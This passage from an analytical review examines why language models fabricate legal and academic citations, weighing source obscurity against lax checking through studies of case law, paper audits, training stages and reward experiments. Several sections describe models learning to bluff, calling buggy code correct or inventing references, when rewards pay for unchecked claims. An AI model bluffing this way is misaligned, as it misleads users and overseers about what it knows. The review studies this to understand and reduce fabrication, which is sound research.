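Comparing Supreme Court cases with one another avoids this problem. Dahl and colleagues ranked them by PageRank, a score that gives a case more weight when heavily cited cases cite it. Errors fell as prominence rose, and for every model except Llama 2 they fell much faster above roughly the 90th percentile. The models did best on decisions from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest ones. Among the appeals courts, the models made the most errors on cases from the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider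 the most influential. Neither explanation obviously accounts for this, since the D.C. Circuit's decisions are as easy to look up as any other circuit's.

The same data allow a rough comparison between questions about the same case, some of which are harder to check than others. Anyone with the opinion can see in seconds who wrote it, but checking whether it supports a statement of the holding takes legal training. Error rates rose with the difficulty of checking, to at least 59% for the core legal question and 63% for the holding. But questions that are harder for a person to check are usually also harder for a model to answer, since stating a holding takes more than remembering a caption. Comparing questions about the same case therefore doesn't separate the two causes either.

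These error rates include more than fabrication. The question closest to a request for citations asked the models to name a case that a given opinion cites, and Dahl and colleagues marked an answer wrong whether the case was invented or was real but not cited in that opinion. The models did well when asked only whether a case existed, but partly because they tended to say yes to any case, including fake ones. Schwartz also got a yes when he asked whether *Varghese* was real. The models rarely declined to answer, so obscurity mainly changed how often they were right, not how often they answered.

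Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison by prominence on current models. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), who found in *Who Checks the Citations?* that citation hallucination did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. Demir's own experiment uses 5,314 excerpts from court opinions, each with five candidate holdings for a cited case. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, and the models could answer that none of the options applied. Six text-generating models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. So models were still guessing in 2026, but Demir did not sort the cases by prominence.

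In a side test of memory with 406 items, Demir gave the models only each case's citation, without the excerpt, and asked them to pick the holding from the five options. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 74% of the time and the older GPT-4o-mini 35%, while guessing would give 20%. The strongest models have evidently stored a good deal about individual cases. However, every case had been cited by at least one later court, so the sample leaves out the most obscure decisions.

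In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator reviewed every mention of a law or precedent in the models' exam answers and judged 66.9% of the precedents hallucinated, against 14.8% of the laws. These figures include real sources that the model misquoted. Articles of a national code appear in many documents and take seconds to look up, whereas most individual precedents appear in fewer documents and take longer to find. Either the obscurity of precedents or the difficulty of checking them could therefore explain the gap.

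### Famous and obscure papers

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports that they found 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist.

Naser also summarises two studies that varied the topic. Linardon and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28 to 29% of those on mental disorders less familiar to the public, such as body dysmorphic disorder. Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, found that over 30% of GPT-3.5's references in economics did not exist, and that its references became less reliable as requests became more specialised. Shao (2025), in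 *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites a study by Volk and colleagues (2025) in which ChatGPT fabricated only 0.6% of references on scientific topics with a broad consensus. Shao calls this evidence "episodic".

Looking up a paper takes about the same effort for all of these topics. Anyone can search a free index such as Crossref for a paper's title, whether the paper is about depression or body dysmorphic disorder. Paywalls hide an article's text but not its title, authors or journal, so they make a support check harder but barely affect an existence check. Comparing paywalled with free articles would therefore be a poor way to test whether raters' neglect of existence checks caused fabrication. Court decisions would suit the test better, because some of them appear in no free database.

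Naser's own audit is much larger than these studies. It covered 101 topics in four fields: structural engineering, climate and environment, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. Naser asked ten commercial models, without web search, for the most important and influential papers on each topic, and separately for the most significant advances of 2020 to 2025. The models answered each request three times. Naser told them to cite only papers they were confident existed and also to list at least eight, but these instructions conflict when a model can recall fewer than eight.

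A program extracted 69,557 references and searched for each one in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It scored the best match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on the authors and the year. Naser counted a reference as real if it scored at least 80 and as hallucinated otherwise. By that rule, the overall hallucination rate was 41.7%, ranging from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

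Naser's rule is too strict. It counts references that score between 65 and 79 as hallucinated, but when Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 of them, the model judged 71 genuine. References in that band make up 58% of those counted as hallucinated, so counting them all as real cuts the overall hallucination rate to about 17%.

| Model | References | Fabricated, cut-off at 80 | Fabricated, cut-off at 65 |
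|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

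Most of the references that fail even the looser rule are distorted versions of real titles. They are more like the brief's *Zicherman* citation, which put a real case name on an invented decision, than like *Varghese*. Only 6% of the references that Naser first counted as hallucinated did not detectably resemble any indexed publication.

Several of the audit's results suggest that memory matters. The larger model fabricated less than the smaller one in both pairs that Naser compared, Llama 4 Maverick against Scout and GPT-5-mini against nano, and this holds at either cut-off. The real references were to unusually well-known papers, with a median citation count of about 360 to 1,130 depending on the model, while a typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. Between 77% and 92% of them were free to read, compared with 50 to 55% of the literature as a whole. Fabrication was lowest in language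 processing and AI, at 26.6%, and highest in structural engineering, at 50.1%. Research in language processing and AI is widely available online, while structural engineering research appears mainly in subscription journals.

Memory doesn't fully explain fabrication, because Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated more than its predecessor at either cut-off. Naser can't say why, but the possibilities include that the training text had less academic material, that the increase was a side effect of post-training, and that Anthropic didn't test for fabrication.

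### Recent and seminal works

Recent papers also tend to be more obscure, because they have had less time to collect mentions and may be newer than the training text. Naser reports that models fabricated 74.1% of references when asked for recent advances and 55.0% when asked for seminal papers. Every model did worse on the recent ones, by 12 points (GPT-5-mini) to 24 points (Llama 4 Scout). A recent paper is as easy to look up as an old one, so again obscurity varied and the cost of checking that a paper exists didn't.

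But these two percentages can't cover the same references as the overall rate of 41.7%, because the overall rate would then lie between them. Naser does not state how many references each percentage covers. Most likely, the total includes an easier exercise, in which the models picked five papers from a supplied list. The response counts are consistent with this. Each model gave 1,515 responses on average, of which 606 should be the requests described above (101 topics, two wordings, three repetitions) and 303 belong to a control that produced no references. The remaining 606 would be the list exercise. At five papers each, that is 3,030 references per model, or about 30,000 of the 69,557.

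If so, the headline rates understate how often models fabricate when they cite from memory, and the ranking of models is partly misleading. GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 references, so only about 500 would have come from memory, and its low rate would mostly reflect copying from a list. But the numbers don't fully fit this explanation. GPT-5-nano would have given about 260 references from memory, yet 767 of its references failed the match, so the program would also have had to reject hundreds of papers from the list. And the test statistic Naser reports for the comparison fits about 23,000 references if the two groups were equal in size, while the list exercise would leave about 39,000. Naser has released the data, so somebody could recount. Until then, the direction of the difference is more reliable than either percentage, because it was the same for all ten models.

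The list exercise may also have inflated another of Naser's results. Titles that only one model produced matched a real publication 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more models produced. Naser interprets this to mean that a model recalls real references consistently and makes up different false ones each time. That seems right, and it fits the memory explanation, but models that pick from the same list of papers would also agree with one another.

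Naser's control instructions told the models not to cite papers, authors or references, so the absence of formal citations in all 3,030 responses shows that the models followed instructions. Naser instead concludes from it that requests for citations induce fabrication. A proper control would use questions about the topic that don't mention citations. Schwartz's first question to ChatGPT was closer to that and also produced no cases, but that is only one conversation.

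### Familiarity as a free check

So far, obscurity has varied while the effort of a look-up stayed about the same. That doesn't favour the rare-facts explanation, because raters don't have to look up every citation to judge it. A rater who has heard of *Brown v. Board of Education* knows that it exists and would notice if an assistant got its outcome wrong, so they can usually skip the look-up. Hardly anyone would notice an invented Eleventh Circuit decision about an airline without looking it up. Obscure sources are therefore both less familiar to the model and harder for the rater to check.

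To put this into the earlier reward condition, split the detection rate in two. Let $k$ be the chance that a rater spots a fabrication from memory, and $\ell$ the chance that a rater who has not spotted it looks the citation up. Then

$$d = k + (1-k)\,\ell$$

The invented figures below illustrate how the two effects combine. As before, $p$ is the chance that a guessed citation is real.

| | Familiar topic | Obscure topic |
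|---|---|---|
| Guess is real, $p$ | 90% | 20% |
| Rater spots a fabrication from memory, $k$ | 50% | 2% |
| Rater looks up the rest, $\ell$ | 5% | 5% |
| Detection rate, $d$ | 52.5% | 6.9% |
| Guesses that are fabricated and caught, $(1-p)\,d$ | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Guesses that are fabricated and rewarded, $(1-p)(1-d)$ | 4.8% | 74.5% |

Raters catch about one guess in nineteen on each topic, so guessing looks equally safe on both, although the model fabricates eight times as often on the obscure topic. With the earlier limit of 0.4, guessing scores much higher than admitting ignorance in both columns.

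Either of two changes would remove most of the fabrications on the obscure topic. If raters looked everything up, they would catch 10% of guesses on the familiar topic and 80% on the obscure one. Guessing would then earn more reward than admitting ignorance only on the familiar topic, and a model that could tell the topics apart would learn to admit ignorance on the obscure one. If instead the model had stored the obscure sources as reliably as the familiar ones, only 10% of its guesses would be fabricated, even if raters checked no more carefully than before. A high rate of fabrication on obscure topics therefore can't show whether careless checking or poor storage caused it.

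The freelancers who rated answers for InstructGPT were not chosen for legal knowledge and would have recognised perhaps a few dozen Supreme Court decisions. Yet in the data from Dahl and colleagues, errors drop sharply across roughly the top tenth of the 5,000 Supreme Court cases sampled, which is several hundred cases. The models also did better on appeals court cases than on district court cases, although a lay rater would recognise almost none of either. Raters' familiarity therefore seems too limited to explain much of the pattern in law, and the models' memory is the more likely cause. The argument is weaker for academic references, where a developer might hire a biologist to rate answers about biology.

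A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same text, one with raters who know a field well and one with raters who don't. This would change $k$ without changing the model's memory. If the copy with knowledgeable raters fabricated fewer citations to well-known sources in that field but just as many to obscure ones, fabrication would depend partly on how familiar the source is.

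### Errors about images

According to the approval explanation, errors survive where people don't catch them. But errors that people rarely catch might also be harder for a model to avoid, in which case they would survive even if training didn't use human approval. An experiment by Pang and colleagues can serve as a control, because they first measured how often people catch each error and then trained models on correctness.

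Pang and colleagues showed 65 volunteers images with written claims about them. Five people judged each claim, with a 20-second limit. A false claim was classed as obvious if at least four of the five judged it correctly, and as elusive if at most two did, or if three did and the median response took longer than 12 seconds. For one picture of a boat, 80% of people rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% rejected the claim that the boat was wooden. The full set has 1,114 obvious items, 715 elusive ones and 899 with no false claim.

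Pang and colleagues then trained three models that take images as well as text. The models had to answer questions about the images, and sometimes to find and correct a false claim. The reward depended only on whether the answer matched a reference answer that people had reviewed beforehand. If the wording differed, another model compared the two. Because the reward didn't depend on raters' approval, a false claim that most people miss lowered the reward as much as one that everybody catches.

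| Model | Obvious items: accuracy before and after | Errors removed | Elusive items: accuracy before and after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.5%, 76.6% | 53% | 27.9%, 44.5% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.0%, 82.6% | 49% | 37.9%, 58.9% | 34% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 53.4%, 80.6% | 58% | 32.7%, 56.8% | 36% |

Training removed a larger share of the obvious errors than of the elusive ones in all three models, and the gap was widest in the smallest model. So errors that people miss can outlast errors that people catch even when no careless rater is involved. In percentage points, however, the middle model improved more on the elusive items (21 points) than on the obvious ones (17). All three models were also much worse on the elusive items before this training. They had presumably already been through some post-training, so human raters may have contributed to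 that initial gap.

The training algorithm may partly explain why elusive errors lasted longer. It has the model answer each question eight times, compares the right answers with the wrong ones, and drops the question if all eight are wrong. A model that never identifies the boat's material correctly therefore learns nothing from that question, however reliable the checking is. The same would happen with a court case that the model has never stored, because all eight citations would be fabricated and the algorithm would drop the question.

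Pang and colleagues also tested whether people could catch the remaining errors. Ten people looked at 100 false sentences from each version of the LLaVA model, without knowing which version had written them. They caught 70% of the errors from the original model and 60% of those from the model trained on correctness, and took slightly longer on the second set. Wen and colleagues had found a similar effect when the reward imitated hurried raters, and a much smaller one when it reflected the truth. In Pang and colleagues' test, errors became harder to spot even though the reward was truthful, probably because training had removed more of the easy ones. The evidence is limited because the test used ten judges and one model and gave no margin of error. The prompt also urged the models to "make bold inferences" about unclear details.

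In a further version, Pang and colleagues penalised a wrong answer more heavily when fewer people had judged that item correctly. This removed 36%, 43% and 48% of the elusive errors in the three models, compared with 23%, 34% and 36% without the extra penalty. People also caught 77% of the errors that this version of the LLaVA model made. Every model still lost a larger share of its obvious errors than of its elusive ones, so the penalty narrowed the gap but did not close it. The method works only when somebody already knows the right answers, which for citations would mean that somebody had already looked them up.

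These errors concern images, so they are only loosely comparable to fabricated citations. An elusive claim about a hat or a boat is hard to judge even with the image on the screen, and the same blurry detail may be unclear to both the person and the model. An invented case is easy to expose once someone opens the right volume, but getting that far takes time and access. Because volunteers had only 20 seconds, the study tested what people can see quickly, not how much effort they would put into checking. Pang and colleagues also had no version trained on people's approval, so their results can't show how much wider the gap would have been if the model had been rewarded according to the volunteers' quick judgements.

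## Whether feedback training raises the rate of fabrication

A more direct way to test the effect of training on approval is to ask the same questions of a model at each stage of its training and look up the citations it gives. Naboulsi did this with open models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. He publicly registered his predictions and statistical methods before running any model, which makes it harder to present a disappointing result as a success.

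### Questions and models

Naboulsi prepared 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. In each field, 100 questions call for a well-known source, such as a Supreme Court decision with at least 100 citations. Another 100 call for a real source with only 2 to 49 citations, such as a district court decision. The last 100 ask about works that don't exist. He searched four databases for each invented work and rejected any that closely resembled a real one.

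The main analysis covers twelve models in three families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters (8B), Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. Each family has a base model, a version trained on demonstrations, a version trained on preferences and a finished assistant. The preference stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In the two Tülu families, the final stage is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Naboulsi later added three models: the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5 72B.

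All twelve models answered every question four times, with a different prompt each time. One prompt contained only the question. Another asked for at least two academic citations. A third told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and the fourth asked for at least three substantial paragraphs without mentioning sources. The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations.

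### How he identified fabrications

An automatic verifier first searched for each citation in scholarly indexes or, for court cases, in CourtListener, a free database of decisions. A language model with web search then reviewed those the verifier had rejected or could not settle. It treated a wrong year as a minor error, but counted a real title paired with another work's authors as fabricated. Both steps checked only whether the cited work existed, so a real paper cited for something it doesn't say passed as genuine.

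Naboulsi tested this procedure against citations that he had checked by hand. On 50 of them, the verifier alone agreed with him 46% of the time, and the verifier and reviewer together agreed with him 96% of the time. But 88% of the 50 were real, so a program that called everything real would have agreed with him 88% of the time. On a harder set of 150, the combined procedure was right about 72% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "real". It caught 78% of the fabrications in that set. Of 60 sampled citations that the reviewer had called fabricated, 48 were fabricated. Nobody else labelled any citations, so we don't know how often another careful person would have disagreed with him.

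The measurement had two problems. First, 8 of 20 sampled citations that the verifier had accepted as real were fabricated. Naboulsi sent 6,852 accepted citations to the reviewer, which rejected 27% of them. He reports results with and without this correction, and the effect has the same direction in both. The figures below include the correction.

Second, the reviewer's behavior changed during the run. After 16,500 citations, the share it judged without any recorded look-up rose from 1.6% to 12.9%, and the share it called fabricated rose from 37% to 49%. The look-up rate later returned to normal, but the share called fabricated did not. This probably inflates the overall measured rate of fabrication, but he found no sign that it affected some training stages more than others.

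The reviewer could not search CourtListener when checking legal citations. Almost half of its verdicts on them followed a single look-up, and 90% of those verdicts were "real". One search may find a case with the right name but miss that the volume and page belong to something else, as with the *Zicherman* citation in the *Mata* brief. Legal fabrication could therefore be higher than the study reports.

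### Which stage adds most

The paper's main result is that fabrication rises from 4.8% of answers in base models to 56.7% in finished assistants. Both figures are statistical estimates for the obscure-source questions only, although the abstract describes the rise as "across the board". When all fifteen models are included, the same estimate rises from 8.1% to 44.8%.

| Stage | OLMo 2 13B | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B |
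|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.3% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| After demonstrations | 34.1% | 35.6% | 28.5% |
| After preference training | 49.4% | 51.1% | 40.7% |
| Finished assistant | 48.9% | 52.8% | 40.7% |

Demonstrations added 20 to 31 percentage points to the fabrication rate, 60 to 68% of the total rise in each family. Preference training added another 12 to 16 points, and the final optimisation step changed almost nothing. Naboulsi correctly concludes that the final step is not responsible, but in the Tülu models that step rewards checkable answers. Preference training is the step that resembles rater approval, and it contributed substantially to the rise.

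This suggests that demonstrations are a larger cause of fabrication than rater approval. But preference training always came after demonstrations, so we can't tell what it would have done to a base model. The study also doesn't examine whose preferences were used. Developers of open models often use a language model to judge responses, and it may be no more likely than a hurried freelancer to look up a citation.

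The rates in the table also depend heavily on how Naboulsi scored answers. An answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations is fabricated, and as honest if it has no citations. Base models rarely cite anything, so this scoring favors them. A fairer comparison, pooled here over the three families, divides the number of answers with a fabricated citation by the number with any citation.

| Stage | Answers that cite anything | Citations per citing answer | Citing answers with a fabrication |
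|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15% | 1.3 | 48% |
| After demonstrations | 61% | 1.4 | 53% |
| After preference training | 80% | 1.7 | 58% |
| Finished assistant | 80% | 1.7 | 59% |

On this measure fabrication rises by 11 points, not by a factor of six or seven. It hardly changes in OLMo 2 (about 63% before and after feedback training) or the larger Tülu family (about 48%). Only the smaller Tülu model gets clearly worse, from 44% to 65%. The pooled rise could come from answers citing more references. If each citation independently had a 40% chance of being fake, answers with 1.3 citations would contain a fabrication about 49% of the time and answers with 1.7 about 58%.

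This arithmetic is rough because the base models' citing answers come from a different mix of questions and prompts, and some of their "citations" may be titles copied from the question, which base models often repeated. Still, the result fits the rare-facts explanation, under which a base model should fabricate about as often per citation as the assistant made from it. Post-training seems mainly to have made these models cite more, including when they had no source to cite. Users therefore still get many more invented references, and preference training contributed by raising both the share of answers with citations and the number of citations in each.

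### A prediction that failed

Each training stage multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 2.4 overall. Naboulsi expected a larger increase on questions about obscure sources, where an honest answer would often admit ignorance and an invented one would look better. The extra multiplier for those questions was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), which is compatible with no difference. With fifteen models, it was 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction from what Naboulsi expected.

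The first of these results is weak evidence because he had planned to use 23 models but ran only 12. With 12 models, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered, or 54% under the stricter threshold for testing several hypotheses at once. With 15 models, these figures rose to 83% and 69%. The first analysis could have missed a real but modest concentration, though the second was less likely to.

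The failure is evidence against the idea that models learn to bluff selectively, where detection is hardest. It is weaker evidence against careless approval as a cause, because raters who look nothing up would encourage citations everywhere. Both careless approval and demonstrations that teach a model to answer with references would be expected to produce a broad rise.

### Asking for citations

The largest effect came from changing only the prompt. When Naboulsi asked for citations, the estimated share of answers containing a fabrication rose from 34.2% to 73.7% for post-trained models and fell from 9.0% to 0.8% for the three original base models. These changes differ by 47.8 points overall, and by more than 40 points in each of the three fields.

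The rate fell in those base models mainly because they stopped citing, and it did not fall in every base model. In the Qwen2.5 base model, fabrication rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, much as it does in an assistant, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. Including that model shrinks the difference to 41.5 points, while the rise in post-trained models stays at about 40.

The prompt that asked for three paragraphs controls for answer length, and it is a better control than Naser's because it doesn't forbid citations. It raised the fabrication rate in post-trained models to 45.5%. The rate was 28.4 points higher when the prompt asked for citations, or 12.6 points higher without the correction for citations wrongly accepted as real.

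Much of the remaining effect may come from the prompt's requirement of at least two citations. A question about one famous decision has one obvious citation, so the model has to find another. Across all twelve models, fabrication on the well-known sources rose from 16% to 45% when the prompt asked for citations. When Naboulsi adjusted the fifteen-model analysis for the number of citations, the odds ratio for the interaction fell from 6.75 to 2.28. He points out that the adjustment can't divide the effect cleanly, because the request itself increases the number of citations.

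### A scorer that counts citations

Naboulsi tested whether a reward based only on surface features would favour the fabricating models. His scorer uses the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and venues look. He trained it on Tülu answers and tested it on 3,600 pairs of OLMo answers, with one answer in each pair from the base model and one from the finished assistant. It scored the assistant's answer higher in 86% of pairs.

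Almost all of that preference came from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the rate fell to 52%. Only 904 pairs met that condition, and 856 of them were ties. These results therefore don't support the idea that well-made fakes fool a careless judge better than clumsy ones, but 48 decided pairs are too few to rule it out.

The 86% is also limited evidence. Half of the training answers came from post-trained models, which suggests that the scorer learned to tell those from base models' answers. If so, its preference for assistants shows that the same surface differences appear in a second model family, not that raters or commercial reward models count citations. A reward model that did count them would encourage the behaviour Naboulsi measured.

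His own answer to whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The models may also have simply been following instructions, since his control for length doesn't rule this out and he never changed a reward during training. The main analysis includes no commercial model. In an exploratory pilot on one, Claude Haiku, asking for citations multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 2.8 and asking for a longer answer multiplied them by about 6.3, whereas in the open models asking for citations had the larger effect. The results may therefore not carry over to the assistants most people use.

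### Other comparisons before and after training

Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the source text was in the prompt. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju tested toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy in models trained on general-purpose human preferences. They concluded that feedback training does not automatically make a model more trustworthy and often makes it less so. Neither result is about invented references, but together they suggest that the effect of feedback training depends on the kind of error. This fits the idea that raters discourage the errors they can see.

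In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how confident models were in their wrong answers to trivia questions. They put 22,267 questions to five base models and the assistant made from each, and called an error confident if the model gave its words an average probability of at least 95%. Base models made confident errors on 0.2 to 0.5% of questions and assistants on 2.5 to 9.3%, 10 to 35 times as often. The overall share of wrong answers rose proportionally much less, by 8 to 11 percentage points.

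The exact multipliers are unreliable. Huang and colleagues report 1,768 confident errors for the Qwen3 8B assistant in one table and 924 in another, so the multiplier over its base model is 35 or 10. The direction is more consistent, since the assistants still made confident errors 4 to 14 times as often as their base models in a separate test without the usual chat formatting. These errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects.

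The increase in confidence makes fabrications harder to detect. Developers can sometimes catch a guess by asking a question several times and seeing whether the answers differ. But when Huang and colleagues resampled the assistants' confident errors ten times each, 68% reproduced the same false answer. A measure of disagreement between repeated answers separated right from wrong ones moderately well for base models (0.78, where 0.5 is chance) but not for assistants (0.51).

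Huang and colleagues, unlike Naboulsi, also changed the training. Ordinary preference training keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, even when the model has no knowledge to support the preferred one. Huang and colleagues capped the gap for uncertain answers in one model, Mistral-7B, and confident errors fell by up to 35% compared with standard preference training (DPO). This is good evidence that preference training itself contributes to misplaced confidence. The experiment does not show whether unchecked approval was the reason, because it changed the algorithm but not the preferences.

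### Signals inside the model

A model's outputs can look equally confident for real and fabricated citations even when its internal activations differ. Naboulsi looked for such a difference in the finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu model using a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside the network as it writes. A probe trained on general true and false statements was useless on citations. One trained on real and fabricated citations and tested on different questions had a 0.886 chance of ranking a random fabricated citation above a random real one.

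The probe might have detected only that some questions are harder than others. He checked this by measuring how readily the base model cites anything on each question, and that measure predicted fabrication barely better than chance. The measure is crude, with only five possible values per question, and the labels came from the imperfect verification procedure. But the result suggests that the model contains information that training could use to make it cite less when it has no source.

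The results from the prompt instructing models to prefer uncertainty to a wrong citation support the same conclusion. Across all twelve models, it reduced fabrication from 55% to 14% of answers on the questions with no source and from 29% to 8% on the obscure ones, but only from 16% to 11% on the well-known ones. If the models had simply cited less on all questions, fabrication would probably have fallen by similar proportions in all three groups. The models evidently had some ability to hold back when they lacked a source, but they seldom used it without that instruction.

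### Bluffing without a human rater

None of this shows whether a human has to be involved. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models with rewards assigned only by programs. In one task, the model reads a Python function with its specification and decides whether the function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it has to supply an input on which the function fails, and a program tests that input. Tests cannot confirm the answer "correct", because they cannot show that a function has no bugs. The reward is therefore a fixed amount $b$ for "correct", true or not, and $r$ for an input that exposes a bug, so calling a buggy function correct always earns $b$.

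The training algorithm generates a group of $n$ answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose that $k$ of the answers to a buggy function are bluffs and that an attempt to find a failing input succeeds with probability $p$. On average, a bluff beats the group by

$$\frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - p\,r)$$

so training favours bluffing whenever $b$ is larger than $pr$. If "correct" pays 1, a working input pays 1.2 and the model finds one 70% of the time, honest attempts earn 0.84 on average and bluffing wins. If a working input pays 1.5, they earn 1.05 and honesty wins.

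Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule, that honesty survives when $pr/b$ is above 1, on two coding models, on logic puzzles in four set-ups, and on school mathematics. Honesty did not collapse in any run that started above 1. It collapsed in most runs well below 1, but some runs just below 1 recovered because the models got better at finding valid answers before bluffs had replaced them. To confirm that the check caused this, they also ran versions that rewarded honest attempts by lottery, with the same average reward. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the runs with a real check stayed honest, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

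A model can therefore learn to bluff without a human rater if it is rewarded for claims nobody has checked. This supports the core of the approval explanation, though not its focus on people. The experiment doesn't show that commercial training contains such rewards, because Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded unchecked claims on purpose. In the logic puzzles, when they rewarded only answers that a program had verified, the models stayed at least 90% honest throughout.

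The recovery below the threshold probably wouldn't happen with citations. A model can get better at finding bugs through practice, but practice doesn't supply the name and page of a court decision it never stored. For a model without search, $p$ would stay near its starting value on obscure sources, and training would favor bluffing whenever bluffing earned more reward on average. An automatic verifier that gives the benefit of the doubt to a case missing from its database would be awarding $b$.

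The experiments also show that too strong a correction does harm. When the reward for exposing a bug was high enough to put $pr/b$ at 3, the two coding models judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74%. In the mathematics task, "I don't know" was the safe answer and a wrong answer lost points. Calculated from the reported ratios, the penalties were about 3 and 9 points, the same as the two largest that Kalai and colleagues considered. The model kept answering when the penalty was 3, but at 9 it claimed not to know nearly everything, although it had been getting 70% of its answers right. Similar penalties for fabricated citations could make an assistant withhold references it would have got right.

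The evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for at most 200 steps, and many of the results rest on a single run. Like Naboulsi, Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe. They fitted it to tell true conclusions from false ones before training began on the logic puzzles, and after training it still separated them in all ten models that collapsed into bluffing, with scores from 0.92 to 0.99. Training had changed the models' answers but left the distinction in place. The model could work out the truth from the text of those puzzles, though, which isn't possible for an obscure citation.

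## What happens when checking becomes cheap

If raters let fabricated citations through because looking them up took too long, a check that takes almost no time should remove most of them. Programs can now check citations that quickly. In Naser's audit of ten models, database look-ups took a median of 1.2 seconds per citation. At that speed, one program would get through all 69,557 references in about 23 hours. A person who needed two minutes for each would take about 2,300 hours, at a cost of roughly $46,000 at $20 an hour.

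A program usually checks only whether a reference exists. Public databases restrict how fast it can query them, and none lists everything. Naboulsi points out that deciding whether a reference exists means searching the whole published literature.

Developers can run the check while they train a model or while a finished assistant writes its answer. Results so far differ widely, mainly because some models could search for a real source and others had to rely on memory.

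### An automatic verifier in place of the rater

Goyal, a Stanford student, tried the simplest version in a course project, *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, to answer medical questions with references. The model had no search tool, so its references could come only from its training.

An automatic verifier gave the reward. It checks each reference in the answer for a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper. If there is one, the verifier looks it up in the Crossref index and compares the titles. Otherwise it searches Crossref and OpenAlex for the title and authors, and accepts the closest match if the titles are similar enough. On 47 references already known to be real or fake, it accepted no fakes and wrongly rejected about 8% of the real ones. It rejected only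 12 of the 47, so the test included at most 12 fakes.

For an answer with $v$ real references and $f$ fabricated ones, the reward is

$$R = \frac{v - 2f}{v + f} - 0.1\,u$$

where $u$ is the share of sentences without a citation. A fabrication costs twice what a real reference earns, and an answer with no references at all scores −1.

Goyal trained the model on up to 1,479 questions about COVID-19. The algorithm compares answers in groups, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, here with four answers to each question. To measure progress, Goyal had the model answer 40 other medical questions four times each. The counts below cover those 160 answers, and some are calculated from the reported rates.

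| Version of the 8B model | Real references | Fabricated references | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 168 | about 990 | 85.5% |
| After 750 steps | 287 | about 945 | 76.7% |
| After 1,479 steps | about 250 | about 985 | 79.7% |

Goyal emphasises that the best version gave 71% more real references. But the number of fabricated references fell by less than 5%, so a typical answer still contained about six.

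The model stopped improving after step 750 and then got slightly worse, although the decline is small enough to be noise. A smaller, three-billion-parameter model peaked at the same step. Goyal checked whether the model's wording had become less cautious, or its answers too alike for the algorithm to learn from, and found neither. Goyal's best guess is that many small updates had gradually damaged the model's memory of real references.

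Memory seems to be the main limit. Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters, fabricated 68.5% of its references on the same questions without any of this training. Remembering more papers therefore helped more than training for 750 steps with a nearly free and nearly accurate checker, which fits the rare-facts explanation.

Missing knowledge doesn't explain why the model kept citing, though. An answer with no references scores −1, and an answer with references beats that only if more than a third of them are real, leaving aside the small penalty for uncited sentences. Even at its best, the model averaged −1.31, with 23% of its references real, so it would have scored better by citing nothing. Goyal chose −1 to discourage this, but that penalty is too small for a model that remembers so few references. Citing only one reference it was sure of would have scored close to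 1.

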